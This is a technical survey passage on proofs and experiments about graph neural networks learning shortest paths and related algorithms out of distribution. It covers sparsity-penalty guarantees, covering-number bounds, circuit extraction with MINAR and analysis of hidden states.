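For Bellman-Ford, a proof can establish how a network will perform on graphs it was never tested on. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues showed that if a suitable message-passing network reaches a low enough training loss on a few small graphs, it must compute nearly correct distances on graphs of any size. They begin with a network small enough to analyse by hand.

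### A network with five adjustable numbers

The network carries out one step of message passing with five adjustable numbers, p, q, b, r and c:

$$x_v'=\sigma\Big(r\,\min_{u}\,\sigma\big(p\,x_u+q\,w_{uv}+b\big)+c\Big).$$

Here $x_u$ is the distance stored at node u, $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between u and v, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The minimum covers v's neighbours and v itself, as if v had an edge of weight 0 to itself. Nodes not yet reached from the source hold β instead of infinity, where β is a number larger than the sum of all edge weights.

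If r is positive and σ never has a negative number to remove, r and c can move inside the minimum:

$$x_v'=\min_u\big(rp\,x_u+rq\,w_{uv}\big)+rb+c.$$

This is a Bellman-Ford step when rp and rq equal 1 and the biases cancel, so that rb + c = 0. Many settings satisfy these conditions, such as p = q = ½, b = 1, r = 2 and c = −2.

Eight tiny training graphs are enough to force the conditions. Four are single edges of weight 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the source at one end. The right output at the other end is the edge's weight, a. The network could produce an output that does not depend on a in two ways: the node's own value β could win the minimum, or σ could cut the message to zero. Either output is a fixed number, so each can be right for at most one of the four weights. For at least two weights, the network must therefore satisfy

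$$rq\,a+(rb+c)=a.$$

A straight line that agrees with the identity at two points is the identity, so rq = 1 and rb + c = 0. The other four graphs are two-edge paths with a first weight of 10, 12, 14 or 16 and a second weight of 0. The middle node's distance is already set at the start, and the same argument gives rp = 1. The source must keep its value of 0, which rules out biases that cancel only for large distances.

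Real training leaves some error. Nerem and colleagues prove that if the output at every training node is within ε/20 of the correct value, then one step on any graph gives the correct value to within a factor of 1 ± ε, plus or minus another ε. These errors compound over several steps. For example, if rp is 1.1 and the other conditions hold exactly, the computed distances along a path of six edges of weight 1 are 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64, 6.11 and 7.72, instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

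An error that large would be obvious in training, because the network would output 17.6 instead of 16 on one of the two-edge paths. If rp were 1.001, the error on that path would be only 0.016, but the same 0.1% excess ruined the distances on the 1,000-node path in the earlier example.

### Counting the weights that Bellman-Ford needs

A network of ordinary size has far more than five weights, and many settings of them can fit a handful of small graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss by a fixed amount η for every weight or bias that is not zero:

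$$\text{loss}=\text{average error}+\eta\times(\text{number of non-zero weights and biases}).$$

The training set for teaching K steps of Bellman-Ford consists mostly of paths with K + 1 edges. In each of these paths, the first edge has a weight between 0 and 2K, one later edge has weight 0 or 2K + 1, and the rest have weight 0. The set also contains a one-edge path, a two-edge path and one ladder-shaped graph.

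Let M be the number of reachable nodes in the training set, and let η be small enough (the proof gives an explicit limit). If the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, and ε is less than η, then its output $h_v$ satisfies

$$(1-M\varepsilon)\,d_v\le h_v\le(1+M\varepsilon)\,d_v$$

at every node of every graph whose edge weights add up to less than β. Here $d_v$ is the length of the shortest route to v that uses at most K edges. The proof in the appendix ends with 2Mε in place of Mε, which doubles the error but doesn't change the conclusion.

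The main step in the proof is to count how many non-zero weights a network needs to fit the training set. The network has L layers, where L is at least K, and its message and update functions are small networks of m layers each.

The one-edge path has two nodes, which must end with the values 0 and 1. If all the weights in some layer of an update function were zero, that function would give both nodes the same vector, and no later layer could separate them. Every layer of every update function therefore needs at least one non-zero weight, so the network needs at least mL in total.

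The ladder has two rails, $v_0,\dots,v_K$ and $u_0,\dots,u_K$. Edges along a rail have weight 0, while diagonal edges from each node to the next node on the other rail have weight 1. The source is $v_0$, so $v_K$ is at distance 0 and $u_K$ is at distance 1. Apart from the source, the rails look exactly alike. The difference between them moves one place further along only in a layer whose messages depend on both the neighbour's vector and the edge weight, so the network needs K such layers. In each of them the message function needs a non-zero weight in all m of its layers, and one more in the first because it has two inputs to read. This adds mK + K, for a total of

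$$mL+mK+K.$$

Nerem and colleagues also construct a network that executes K steps of Bellman-Ford without error and has exactly this many non-zero weights. For two steps, a network with two layers and one-layer functions needs only six non-zero weights.

A network with fewer non-zero weights has to give some pair of nodes the same value when their distances differ by 1, which adds at least 1/M to the average error. The limit on η ensures that all the weights Bellman-Ford needs cost less than half of that together. A single extra weight costs η, which is more than ε. A network within ε of the minimum must therefore have exactly mL + mK + K non-zero weights, in the same pattern as the hand-built network. Each step then reduces to

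$$h_v^{(k)}=\mu_k\min_u\big(h_u^{(k-1)}+\nu_k\,w_{uv}\big),$$

with only the two numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ left to determine. The training paths determine them up to scale. A two-step network could, for example, double all distances in the first step and halve them in the second.

The theorem thus constrains the procedure as well as the answers. Every intermediate value has to match Bellman-Ford's up to a fixed factor and a small error, so the network comes very close to executing the algorithm faithfully.

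The number of steps is still fixed at K, so a network trained on two steps cannot find a route with three edges unless someone runs it again on its own output. The 2025 abstract claims extrapolation to "arbitrary shortest-path problems", but the abstract of the version published in 2026 at COLT, a learning theory conference, limits the claim to K-step distances.

### Training with and without the penalty

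Gradient descent can't minimise the number of non-zero weights, because a tiny change to a weight normally leaves that number unchanged. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which also tends to push unneeded weights to zero. They trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman-Ford, using the training set from the theorem and eight additional paths that made training easier.

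The 200 test graphs were rings of three or four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and random graphs with half of all possible edges. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. In a simpler experiment with one layer and one step, both versions reached a training error of 0.002, so it was impossible to tell from training error alone which network had learned the algorithm. The test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

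The researchers also tested the two-step networks on sparse random graphs with an average degree of 5. They ran each network once, for two steps, and then three times in a row, for six steps.

| Nodes | Two steps, penalty | Two steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0202 | 0.0022 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0242 | 0.0029 | 0.0881 |
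| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0183 | 0.0041 | 0.0951 |

The two-step errors hardly change with graph size, but this is weak evidence of size generalisation. Two-step results depend only on nodes within two edges, and with an average degree of 5 these neighbourhoods look much the same in graphs of 100 and 1,000 nodes. The six-step results are more informative because six edges are enough to reach most of the graph. At six steps, the error is 23 to 30 times as large without the penalty as with it.

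Without the penalty, the two-step error was about 0.02 on these sparse graphs, compared with 0.288 on the mixed test set. Many of the mixed graphs were dense, so the change in structure probably raised the error more than the change in size did. The benefit of the penalty also depends on the network's design. A narrower two-layer network had a two-step error on 1,000-node graphs of 0.018 with the penalty and 0.031 without it.

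The researchers trained with a substitute penalty, but they could calculate the theorem's own loss afterwards. They report that the penalised networks came close enough to its minimum for the guarantee to apply. Because that minimum is known exactly, anyone can check a finished network against it without knowing how the training went.

### Covering all graphs with finitely many examples

Wittig and colleagues, including Nerem, look for guarantees that cover more than one algorithm. They prove their general theorem with an argument that also works for functions of a single number.

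Suppose a network has to learn a function on the numbers from 0 to 1, and neither the network's output nor the function's value ever changes faster than the input. If the network is trained on the ten points 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, every number from 0 to 1 is within 0.05 of a training point. The network's output and the function's value can each change by at most 0.05 over that distance, so the network's error at any number is at most 0.1 more than its error at the nearest training point.

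The argument has two ingredients. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes, which is 1 in this example. The covering number is the smallest number of points that leaves every possible input within a distance r of one of them, here ten points for r = 0.05. If B is the network's Lipschitz constant, B* is the target's, N is the covering number and ε′ is the average training error, then

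$$\text{error on any input}\le(B+B^*)\,r+N\varepsilon'.$$

The factor N is there because a small average can hide a large error at one training point.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is usually too hard, so Wittig and colleagues use an upper bound computed from the weights. For a plain feedforward network, one such bound is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector. The penalty in their loss applies only when this bound exceeds B*. They also assume that networks whose bound is at most B* can approximate the target as closely as desired.

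To apply the argument to graphs, we need a way to measure the distance between instances. The output of a K-layer network at a node can depend only on the first K levels below the root of that node's computation tree. Two nodes therefore count as close if their trees are similar down to that depth, even if one node is in a graph of ten nodes and the other is in a graph of ten million.

The remaining problem is to show that finitely many trees can represent all the others. This works for the minimum because the minimum doesn't depend on how many neighbours send the same message. If all messages lie between 0 and 1 and we sort them into ten intervals, then, apart from rounding, only the set of occupied intervals matters. There are at most $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ such sets, however many neighbours the node has. A similar argument applies to the mean, because it depends only on the proportions of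 different messages.

Finite training sets of this kind can still be far too large to use. After one step, each neighbour belongs to one of 1,023 classes, so a second step, counted the same way, has more than $2^{1000}$ possible sets of classes. The general theorem proves that a suitable training set exists but gives no practical way to build one, and Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that finding it may take a lot of computation.

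### Shortest paths, knapsack and a faulty PageRank example

The shortest-path problem meets the theorem's conditions because K layers with a minimum aggregator can represent K steps of Bellman-Ford exactly. Wittig and colleagues extend this to other dynamic programs by rewriting them as shortest-path problems.

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In the rewritten problem, node (i, j) represents having considered the first i items and packed a total weight of j. An edge of length 0 represents leaving out the next item, and an edge whose length is minus the item's value represents packing it. The shortest path from start to finish gives the best packing.

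For example, suppose three items weigh 2, 3 and 4, have values 3, 4 and 5, and the weight limit is 5. The shortest route packs the first two items and skips the third. Its length is −3 − 4 + 0 = −7, so the best total value is 7.

Each item needs one step, so the guarantee applies only when the number of items stays below a fixed bound. The weight limit can grow without bound, because raising it adds nodes to the graph but no steps. An ordinary program has to turn the knapsack problem into a graph first, so the network learns only to find the shortest route. The result doesn't conflict with knapsack being NP-hard, because the graph has a node for every possible total weight, and adding one digit to the weight limit makes the graph about ten times as large.

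The paper's third example, PageRank, contains a mistake. PageRank scores a web page highly if highly scored pages link to it. In the paper's version, every score starts at 1, and each step replaces the score $s_v$ of node v with

$$1-\xi+\xi\,\frac{\sum_{u\in N(v)}w_{uv}\,s_u}{\sum_{u\in N(v)}w_{uv}},$$

where ξ is a constant between 0 and 1. The denominator is the weighted degree of the receiving node v, so the fraction is a weighted average of the neighbours' scores. An average of ones is 1, so every node keeps the value 1 at every step on every graph. A network could learn this "algorithm" by ignoring its input.

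In standard PageRank, each node divides its score among its neighbours, so the formula should divide each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own degree. On the four-node graph with edges s–a, s–b, a–b and b–c, where every edge has weight 1 and ξ = 0.85, this gives node b a score of 1.85 and node c a score of 0.43 after one step.

Correcting the formula invalidates the argument that follows it in the paper. In a star with n outer nodes, the hub's score after one step is 0.15 + 0.85n, which grows without limit. A mean aggregator can't produce such scores from bounded messages. The general theorem is unaffected, but PageRank is not an example of it on graphs of unlimited degree.

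### K + 1 training paths

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues replace the enormous covering set with K + 1 paths of K edges each. Each path has K + 1 adjustable numbers: the starting value of its first node and the weights of its K edges. In each training path, a different one of these numbers equals x and the others are 0, so the right answer at the far end is always x.

For K = 2, the three paths are:

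| Starting value | First edge | Second edge | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | x |
| 0 | x | 0 | x |
| 0 | 0 | x | x |

Each path tests one multiplication. If the network effectively multiplies the second edge's weight by 0.9, only the third path shows an error. The penalty is a weighted sum of the absolute values of all weights and biases, so gradient descent can minimize it directly. The penalty pushes the multipliers towards 0 and the training error pushes them towards 1. When x is large, the training error outweighs the penalty.

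The theorem guarantees that if the loss is within ε ≤ ½ of its minimum, the network's output for a K-step distance d is off by at most ε(d + 1) on any graph. It applies only to networks with exactly K layers in which each message to the aggregator is a single number. With longer messages, the aggregator's minimum could combine entries from different neighbours, and the result might describe a route shorter than any that exists. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one specially designed graph to the training set would solve this problem.

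The constants are a more serious obstacle. With N training examples, the theorem requires

$$\eta\ge 2K\,e^{\,m(K^2+3K)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\ge 4mKN\eta.$$

For K = 2, m = 1 and the three training paths, η has to be at least 88,000 and x at least 2.1 million. The lowest possible loss is then about 880,000, and training has to bring the loss within 0.5 of that minimum. For K = 10, η would have to exceed $10^{57}$.

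Wittig and colleagues prove a version without this exponential growth for networks that have no biases. They also outline a proof that avoids it for networks with biases by using each path twice, once with x and once with 2x. A bias adds the same amount to both answers, so comparing them separates the bias from an error in the multipliers.

In practice, much smaller constants seem to work. The researchers compared different penalties with η set to 0.1. On test graphs with 1,024 nodes, the average error was 0.0033 with the theorem's penalty, 0.0056 with an unweighted sum of absolute values, and 0.0369 with a penalty on squared weights. The last figure varied widely across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0557. These results suggest that sparsity helps and that the exact weighting matters less, but the theorem with the exponential constants cannot explain them, because η was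 far below the limit that theorem sets.

### What standard message passing cannot compute

Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard message-passing networks cannot approximate shortest-path costs unless the input marks the source. In a ring of six identical nodes with edges of weight 1, all nodes end up with the same vector. Any function of two nodes' vectors therefore gives the same output for neighbours, which are at distance 1, as for opposite nodes, which are at distance 3. Marking the source removes this limitation. In the researchers' experiments on random graphs with 64 nodes, the average error was 0.97 without a marked source and about 0.003 with one.

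Standard networks also cannot compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, as two six-node graphs show. In the first, edges of weight 1 form two triangles, and three edges of weight 10 connect each node of one triangle to a different node of the other. In the second, edges of weight 1 form a ring, and edges of weight 10 connect opposite nodes.

Every node in both graphs has two edges of weight 1 and one of weight 10, so all computation trees are identical and the network must give the same answer for both graphs. A minimum spanning tree of the first graph has four edges of weight 1 and one of weight 10, for a total weight of 14. A minimum spanning tree of the second has five edges of weight 1, for a total weight of 5.

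Marking a single node is not enough to fix this for all graphs. Wittig and colleagues show that a more powerful design can approximate the cost by running the network once for each node, with that node marked, and combining the results. The impossibility result concerns correctness on every graph, and it has little bearing on the networks trained on Prim's algorithm in earlier experiments. Those networks had a marked starting node and random edge weights, which make identical computation trees very unlikely.

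### Degree and the number of edges

The general theorem does not cover some functions that are easy to compute, such as a node's degree. A network with a sum aggregator can compute the degree exactly, but no finite training set can cover all possible degrees in the sense the theorem requires. If the Lipschitz constant is B, two nodes with different degrees must be at least 1/B apart. Graphs of unlimited size can contain nodes of any degree, so there are infinitely many nodes that are all at least 1/B from one another, and finitely many examples cannot be close to all of them.

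This does not prove that degree is unlearnable. If a network's only adjustable number is a factor that multiplies the sum, a single node of degree 3 is enough to set it to 1, and the network is then right on every graph. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for learning, although Wittig and colleagues call them "necessary" in their conference abstract. The theorem therefore can't explain why the centrality network became less accurate on degree for unfamiliar graph families.

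*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, comes closer to explaining such failures. It studies how networks learn a closely related task, counting a graph's edges. A one-layer network can do this correctly for graphs of every size, but the paper shows that if the training graphs are not diverse enough, training ends with probability 1 in a solution that fails on other sizes.

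A simplified network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be α times the sum of all degrees plus γ times the number of nodes. The right solution is α = ½ and γ = 0, because each edge adds 2 to the sum of degrees. Suppose that every training graph has four nodes and one edge. All that the training data require is

$$2\alpha+4\gamma=1.$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Every training graph gives a gradient along the direction (2, 4), so gradient descent can change the weights only along that line. It reaches the right solution only if the random starting weights satisfy 2α − γ = 1 exactly, which has probability zero.

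Standard penalties do not help in this example. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is α = 0 and γ = ¼, which divides the number of nodes by four. The smallest sum of squares gives α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. On a ring of ten nodes, which has ten edges, the first solution predicts 2.5 and the second predicts 4. Yehudai and colleagues prove that in their network, too, the solution that generalises is generally not the one with the smallest weights by either measure.

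Adding one triangle to the training set solves the problem, because the triangle requires 6α + 3γ = 3, and only α = ½ and γ = 0 satisfy both equations. The sparsity penalty for Bellman-Ford succeeds for a similar reason. Nerem and colleagues chose their paths and ladder so that no network could fit them with fewer weights than Bellman-Ford needs. With less carefully chosen graphs, the sparsest network that fits could be one that doesn't implement Bellman-Ford.

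### From a low loss to a trained network

None of these guarantees for shortest paths shows that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss, which Wittig and colleagues list as an open problem. Xu and colleagues' proof for finding the largest degree covers training by gradient descent, but only for an infinitely wide network. For shortest paths, the evidence that training succeeds comes from experiments with networks of one to three layers, trained on at most three steps of Bellman-Ford. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained much larger networks, but these fell well short of the exact solution that the two had built by hand.

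The theorems also don't show that ordinary training sets are enough. Both Bellman-Ford results require the training set to contain particular paths, most of whose edges have weight 0. The 2019 shortest-path experiments, for example, used edge weights between 0.2 and 1, so their training graphs included no such paths.

The theorem of Nerem and colleagues allows the required paths to be added to an existing training set, but its error bound is proportional to M, the number of nodes in the set, so every additional node weakens the guarantee. The 2019 training set had 700 graphs of 20 nodes, or about 14,000 nodes. With the required paths added to a set of that size, training would have to bring the loss to within about 0.0000007 of its minimum to guarantee distances within 1%.

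## What a trained shortest-path network computes inside

Researchers can test the theorem's prediction of Bellman-Ford's minimum number of non-zero weights by looking inside a trained network. For a network with two layers, two steps of Bellman-Ford, and message and update functions of two layers each, the formula mL + mK + K gives a minimum of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 non-zero weights. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained such a network and searched it for the connections that compute the shortest paths. They reused the small training set and a version of the sparsity penalty from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. Their network has 18,240 weighted connections between neurons, which are units that each compute one number. The source starts with the value 0 and every other node with 1,000, which stands for infinity.

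### How to find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of connections that produces a particular behaviour of the network. The direct way to find one is to delete each connection in turn and measure how much the output changes, but this takes 18,240 runs for every test graph. MINAR estimates the effects of all these deletions from a few runs.

It starts by making a corrupted copy of each graph. The nodes and edges stay the same, but every edge weight becomes 0 and the starting values swap, so that the source holds 1,000 and the other nodes hold 0. The network then runs on both versions. For a connection from neuron i to neuron j, the basic score is

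$$(z_i'-z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \psi_j},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron i's outputs on the clean and corrupted graphs, $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between the network's two final outputs, and the derivative measures how strongly $\mathcal L$ responds to neuron j. If neuron i's output goes from 3 to 7 and the derivative is 0.5, the score is 2. A connection scores highly if it carries information that the corruption destroyed and the final output depends on that information.

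The derivative at a single point can be misleading because a ReLU unit's slope jumps at zero, so one version of the score averages the derivative over 20 inputs between the corrupted graph and the clean one. A graph network uses the same neurons at every node, so MINAR averages each connection's score over all nodes and graphs, then takes the absolute value.

The highest-scoring connections may not form a circuit that can run. MINAR therefore takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit, finds the highest-scoring input-to-output path through it, and adds the whole path. It repeats this until the circuit is large enough. The researchers run the circuit alone to test whether it is sufficient, and run the network without it to test whether it is necessary.

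### Ten connections out of 18,240

The 300 test graphs were small rings, trees, and complete and random graphs with up to 200 nodes. For each graph, the error is the sum of |1 − true distance / predicted distance| over the nodes within two steps of the source.

| | Connections | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | 18,230 | 21,871 |

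The circuit alone does slightly better than the full network. The other 18,230 connections clearly cannot compute distances, though the exact size of the last figure means little because dividing by a prediction close to zero gives an enormous error.

The circuit also has exactly the size the theorem predicts. The theorem requires eight connections to carry a distance through the network's eight layers of weights, and two more to bring in an edge weight at each step. Four other runs with different starting weights produced the same circuit, built from different neurons.

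This circuit was easy to find because the sparsity penalty had already shrunk almost all the other weights. Ranking connections by the size of their weights, without using corrupted graphs, identified the same ten. The result is good evidence that this network executes two steps of Bellman-Ford, but it is not evidence that networks trained on ordinary data without a penalty contain such a clean circuit.

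### Right answers first, the small circuit later

Training lasted 20,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The full network generalised to the test graphs by about epoch 1,000, but the final ten connections did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. The circuits that He and colleagues extracted earlier in training needed 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and 31 at epoch 2,000, with errors of 0.0578 and 0.0565. Performance barely changed as the circuit shrank from 73 connections to ten.

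The network generalised almost as soon as it fitted its training data, and later training changed only how it generalised. This differs from the better-known effect called grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. The extra connections at epoch 1,000 were part of the working computation, which the penalty gradually condensed. Other researchers have found leftover circuits that memorise training examples alongside a general circuit, and that later training removes.

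The guarantee for this training set covers only networks with exactly ten non-zero weights. It could not have applied at epoch 1,000, although the network had already reached its best performance on the test graphs.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how a network can build a minimum out of ReLU units. Its graphs had no edges from nodes to themselves, so the aggregator returned the best offer from the neighbours, a, and the update function had to compare it with the node's own value, b. The trained weights compute approximately

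$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

If a is 4 and b is 3, the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 3. If a is 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 2. The two learned weights in the comparison are 0.5905 and 0.6102, so the network switches when a exceeds b by about 3% rather than when they are equal. This hardly matters at the first step, where b is either 0 or 1,000. The circuit had 17 connections and did not work on its own until about epoch 18,000.

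### Reachability read from a distance

He and colleagues then trained a network on breadth-first search as well. Each node received a second input, 1 for the source and 0 for the rest, and the network had a second output that predicted whether the search reaches the node within two steps. The network predicted reachability on the test graphs with 100% accuracy.

The circuit for both tasks has 11 connections out of 18,432. A separate search would need its own path through all eight layers, but this circuit is almost the same as the one for Bellman-Ford alone. The reachability output depends on a neuron that represents the shortest-path distance, D:

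$$\text{reachability score}=2.6463-0.2927\,D.$$

A positive score means "reachable", so the network classifies a node as reachable if D is below about 9.04. Nodes that the search has not reached still hold a distance of about 1,000, far above this threshold.

The four-node example shows how this rule can fail. With the original weights, the two-step distances of a, b and c are 1, 3 and 5. If D is the distance itself (the paper does not give the neuron's scale), all three are below the cut-off, and the network correctly classifies them as reachable. If every weight is multiplied by ten, the distances become 10, 30 and 50, and the network classifies all three as unreachable. Breadth-first search ignores weights, so its answer does not change. If D were on another scale, the cut-off would correspond to a different distance, but large enough weights would still put the distances above it.

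Reading reachability from distances is a sound method, though it fits the usual definition of a shortcut, which is what He and colleagues call it. A node is reachable within two steps exactly when its two-step distance is finite. The network's cut-off is in the wrong place, but one just below 1,000 would give the right answer on every graph whose edge weights add up to less than 1,000.

Reachable nodes in the training data had small distances and unreached ones had about 1,000, so the network could fit the data with any cut-off in the wide gap between them. The sparsity penalty was also lower for reusing the distance, which takes about one extra connection, than for running a separate search, which takes at least eight. Adding a few training graphs with very heavy edges would probably move the cut-off without requiring the network to learn a separate search.

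The test set contained graphs of new sizes and shapes, but none of them revealed that the network was using distances, as Bellman-Ford does, instead of running breadth-first search. Distinguishing the two methods requires changing the edge weights while keeping the same edges. That test seems pointless for breadth-first search, which ignores weights, unless one already knows that the network uses distances. Comparing intermediate states would not have helped either, because after each step of Bellman-Ford, the nodes with a distance below 1,000 are exactly those that breadth-first search has reached. A decoder with a suitable cut-off would therefore recover every hint.

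Whether the network performs breadth-first search depends partly on the definition, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that researchers have no precise notion of a valid interpretation. The evidence is also slightly incomplete, because the circuit alone classified 98.3% of nodes correctly, compared with 100% for the full network. Connections outside the circuit therefore affect the answer for some nodes. Without the circuit, accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same as calling every node reachable.

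### Seven algorithms in one network

In a harder case, He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph algorithms, using sparse random graphs with 4 to 16 nodes. The algorithms share one processor, as in the generalist network of Ibarz and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
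| Dijkstra | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Articulation points | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | 78.7% | 88.2% |

Articulation points are nodes whose removal disconnects the graph. Accuracy on these and on bridges rises with graph size, presumably because the larger graphs have more edges per node and therefore fewer of both, so "no" is the right answer more often.

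Networks do worst on depth-first search here, as they often do. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether its long, complicated hints were the cause. They gave breadth-first search equally long hints that add one neighbour at a time, and a network trained on them still averaged 92.9% on larger graphs. When they cut the depth-first search hints to the two kinds used for breadth-first search, accuracy was still only 11.7%. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the algorithm's sequential nature, which they suggest makes it hard for networks to learn in general.

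For each of the seven tasks, MINAR found a circuit containing less than 1% of the processor's 99,712 connections. He and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the total size of the weights they share, divided by the total size of the weights in either. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped substantially, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The textbook methods for finding articulation points and bridges rely on depth-first search. This overlap might explain why joint training on related algorithms can help.

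However, circuits that share weights may not share a procedure. Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford receive the same inputs, and their corrupted graphs remove the same information, so their circuits could overlap because they use the same inputs. This explains the overlap in the other group less well, because depth-first search is the only algorithm in that group with a marked source. But a network that gets 36% of depth-first pointers right on large graphs cannot be using a reliable depth-first search for its other tasks. Removing the circuit for one algorithm and measuring how much the others get worse would test more directly whether they share a procedure.

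There may also be other good explanations besides these circuits, as there were for the small networks that computed "exclusive or". The forum post *how far can observation take us* argues that comparing the inputs and outputs of rival subcircuits does not settle the choice between them, even on inputs far outside the training distribution. Ten connections in a pattern fixed by a theorem leave little room for alternatives, but a circuit of several hundred connections leaves much more.

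### The geometry of hidden states

Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, studied the hidden states as a whole rather than tracing connections. They trained a simplified network, whose only nonlinear part was the maximum aggregator, on Bellman-Ford. At each step they recorded every node's 128-number vector and combined these into one vector for the graph by taking the largest value in each position. They then applied principal component analysis to the graph vectors.

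Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation across graphs and steps, compared with 2.3% if the variation were spread evenly over all 128 directions. Most of that variation came from changes between one step and the next. With each graph's whole run treated as a single point, three directions accounted for 63.5%. Both figures describe summaries of graphs, so they do not show that three numbers are enough to store every node's distance.

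They also changed edge weights in ways that leave the algorithm's choices the same. Give each node v an arbitrary number h(v), and replace the weight of the edge from u to v with

$$w(u,v)+h(u)-h(v).$$

Along any path, the added numbers cancel except at the two ends, so all routes between the same two nodes change in length by the same amount. In the four-node example, if h(b) is 0.5 and the other values are 0, the edges into b become 0.5 shorter and the edge from b to c becomes 0.5 longer. Bellman-Ford now gives b the distances 3.5 and then 2.5, instead of 4 and then 3, but b's predecessor still switches from s to a at step 2, and c's distances stay at 5 and 4.

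Eight families of graphs related in this way formed eight clearly separate clusters. Mirjanić and colleagues take this as a sign that the network groups graphs by how the algorithm runs on them. But graphs in one family also have similar edge weights, so the clusters might reflect similar inputs. Testing equally large weight changes that do alter the algorithm's choices would help distinguish these explanations.

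Within each cluster, the hidden states varied mainly along one direction. The network could ignore this direction if it needed only the algorithm's choices. To test whether it did, the researchers interfered with that direction.

| Change to the hidden state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.6% |
| Noise in a random direction | 93.2% |
| Noise along the cluster's direction | 88.6% |
| Cluster's direction removed | 63.5% |
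| Everything except that direction removed | 71.7% |

The network clearly uses this direction, probably because changing the weights also changes the distances, which the network needs to compare routes at the next step.

The hidden states moved less with each step and seemed to converge from about the fifth step onwards. Bellman-Ford also converges, after which extra steps change nothing, but extra steps made the network's answers worse, though less so than stopping early. Nearly all nodes that ended with a wrong predecessor had the right one at some earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had it. In a ten-node example from a more powerful network, every reached node had the right predecessor after step 4, but three switched to wrong ones at step 5. In each case, the two routes had similar predicted lengths, such as 1.69 and 1.60. Unlike these networks, Bellman-Ford always keeps a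 shortest route once it has found one.

The researchers compared the simplified network's final answers with those of Bellman-Ford and three deliberately faulty versions of it. One faulty version compared only single edge weights, one shrank distances at each step and one added noise. The network's answers were closest to those of the correct algorithm, but it failed on long distances, and every prediction above 1.5 came with a wrong predecessor. The more powerful network didn't fail this way, so the problem may be specific to the simplified design.

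These findings led to two proposed fixes. One replaces the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average dominated by the largest message, so that the network can also learn from messages that are nearly as large. The other shrinks the hidden state by 10% at each step to keep values in the range seen in training. Mirjanić and colleagues report that their changes gave the best score on most of the thirty CLRS algorithms, but they compared three modified versions with one baseline. If all four were equally good, the baseline would be expected to come first on 7.5 algorithms, and it came first on 11. Softmax alone beat the baseline on 15 of the 30. The diagnosis may be right for Bellman-Ford, but the benchmark results give little support for the fixes as general improvements.

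### Trained weights against compiled weights

Trained networks can also be compared with the compiled networks of Saldyt and Kambhampati, which are attention networks whose weights they set by hand. In the Bellman-Ford version, each node stores four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own position. Large weights make each node attend almost entirely to the reached neighbour that offers the shortest route. If the search has reached none of its neighbours, the node attends to itself and keeps its state.

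The trained networks' accuracy in predicting hints faded after the first steps, even for breadth-first search, just as the resemblance in attention patterns did. Across training runs, neither measure of faithfulness was strongly related to the accuracy of the answers. Both measures are weaker evidence than a circuit would be, because a trained network may carry out the algorithm in a different form.

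The compilation revealed a reason to doubt that the trained networks follow Bellman-Ford. In the standard design, edge weights affect how much attention a node gives each neighbour, but they are not part of the content it receives. The network therefore has no natural place to add an edge weight to a distance, and may leave much of that addition to the decoder, which also receives the edge weights. When Saldyt and Kambhampati fed edge weights directly into the hidden state, average accuracy rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run barely improved.

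The effect was much larger in networks with only four numbers per node, the same size as the compiled network. Their average accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 39% to 74%. But even in an experiment with 1,024 seeds, the best of these small networks reached only 88.8%.

Ordinary training can also move a network away from an exact solution. When the researchers started from compiled weights and trained further, average accuracy fell to just over 80% and varied widely with the order of the training data. They suggest that the compiled solution is fragile because so much depends on single numbers, and that training on small random batches adds noise. The ten-connection circuit in MINAR is just as sparse, but it persisted from about epoch 3,000 until training ended at epoch 20,000. That network was trained on all its examples at once, with a penalty that favors sparse weights, so the fragility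 may come more from the training method than from sparsity itself.

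## A search network that fits every training step and fails on deep graphs

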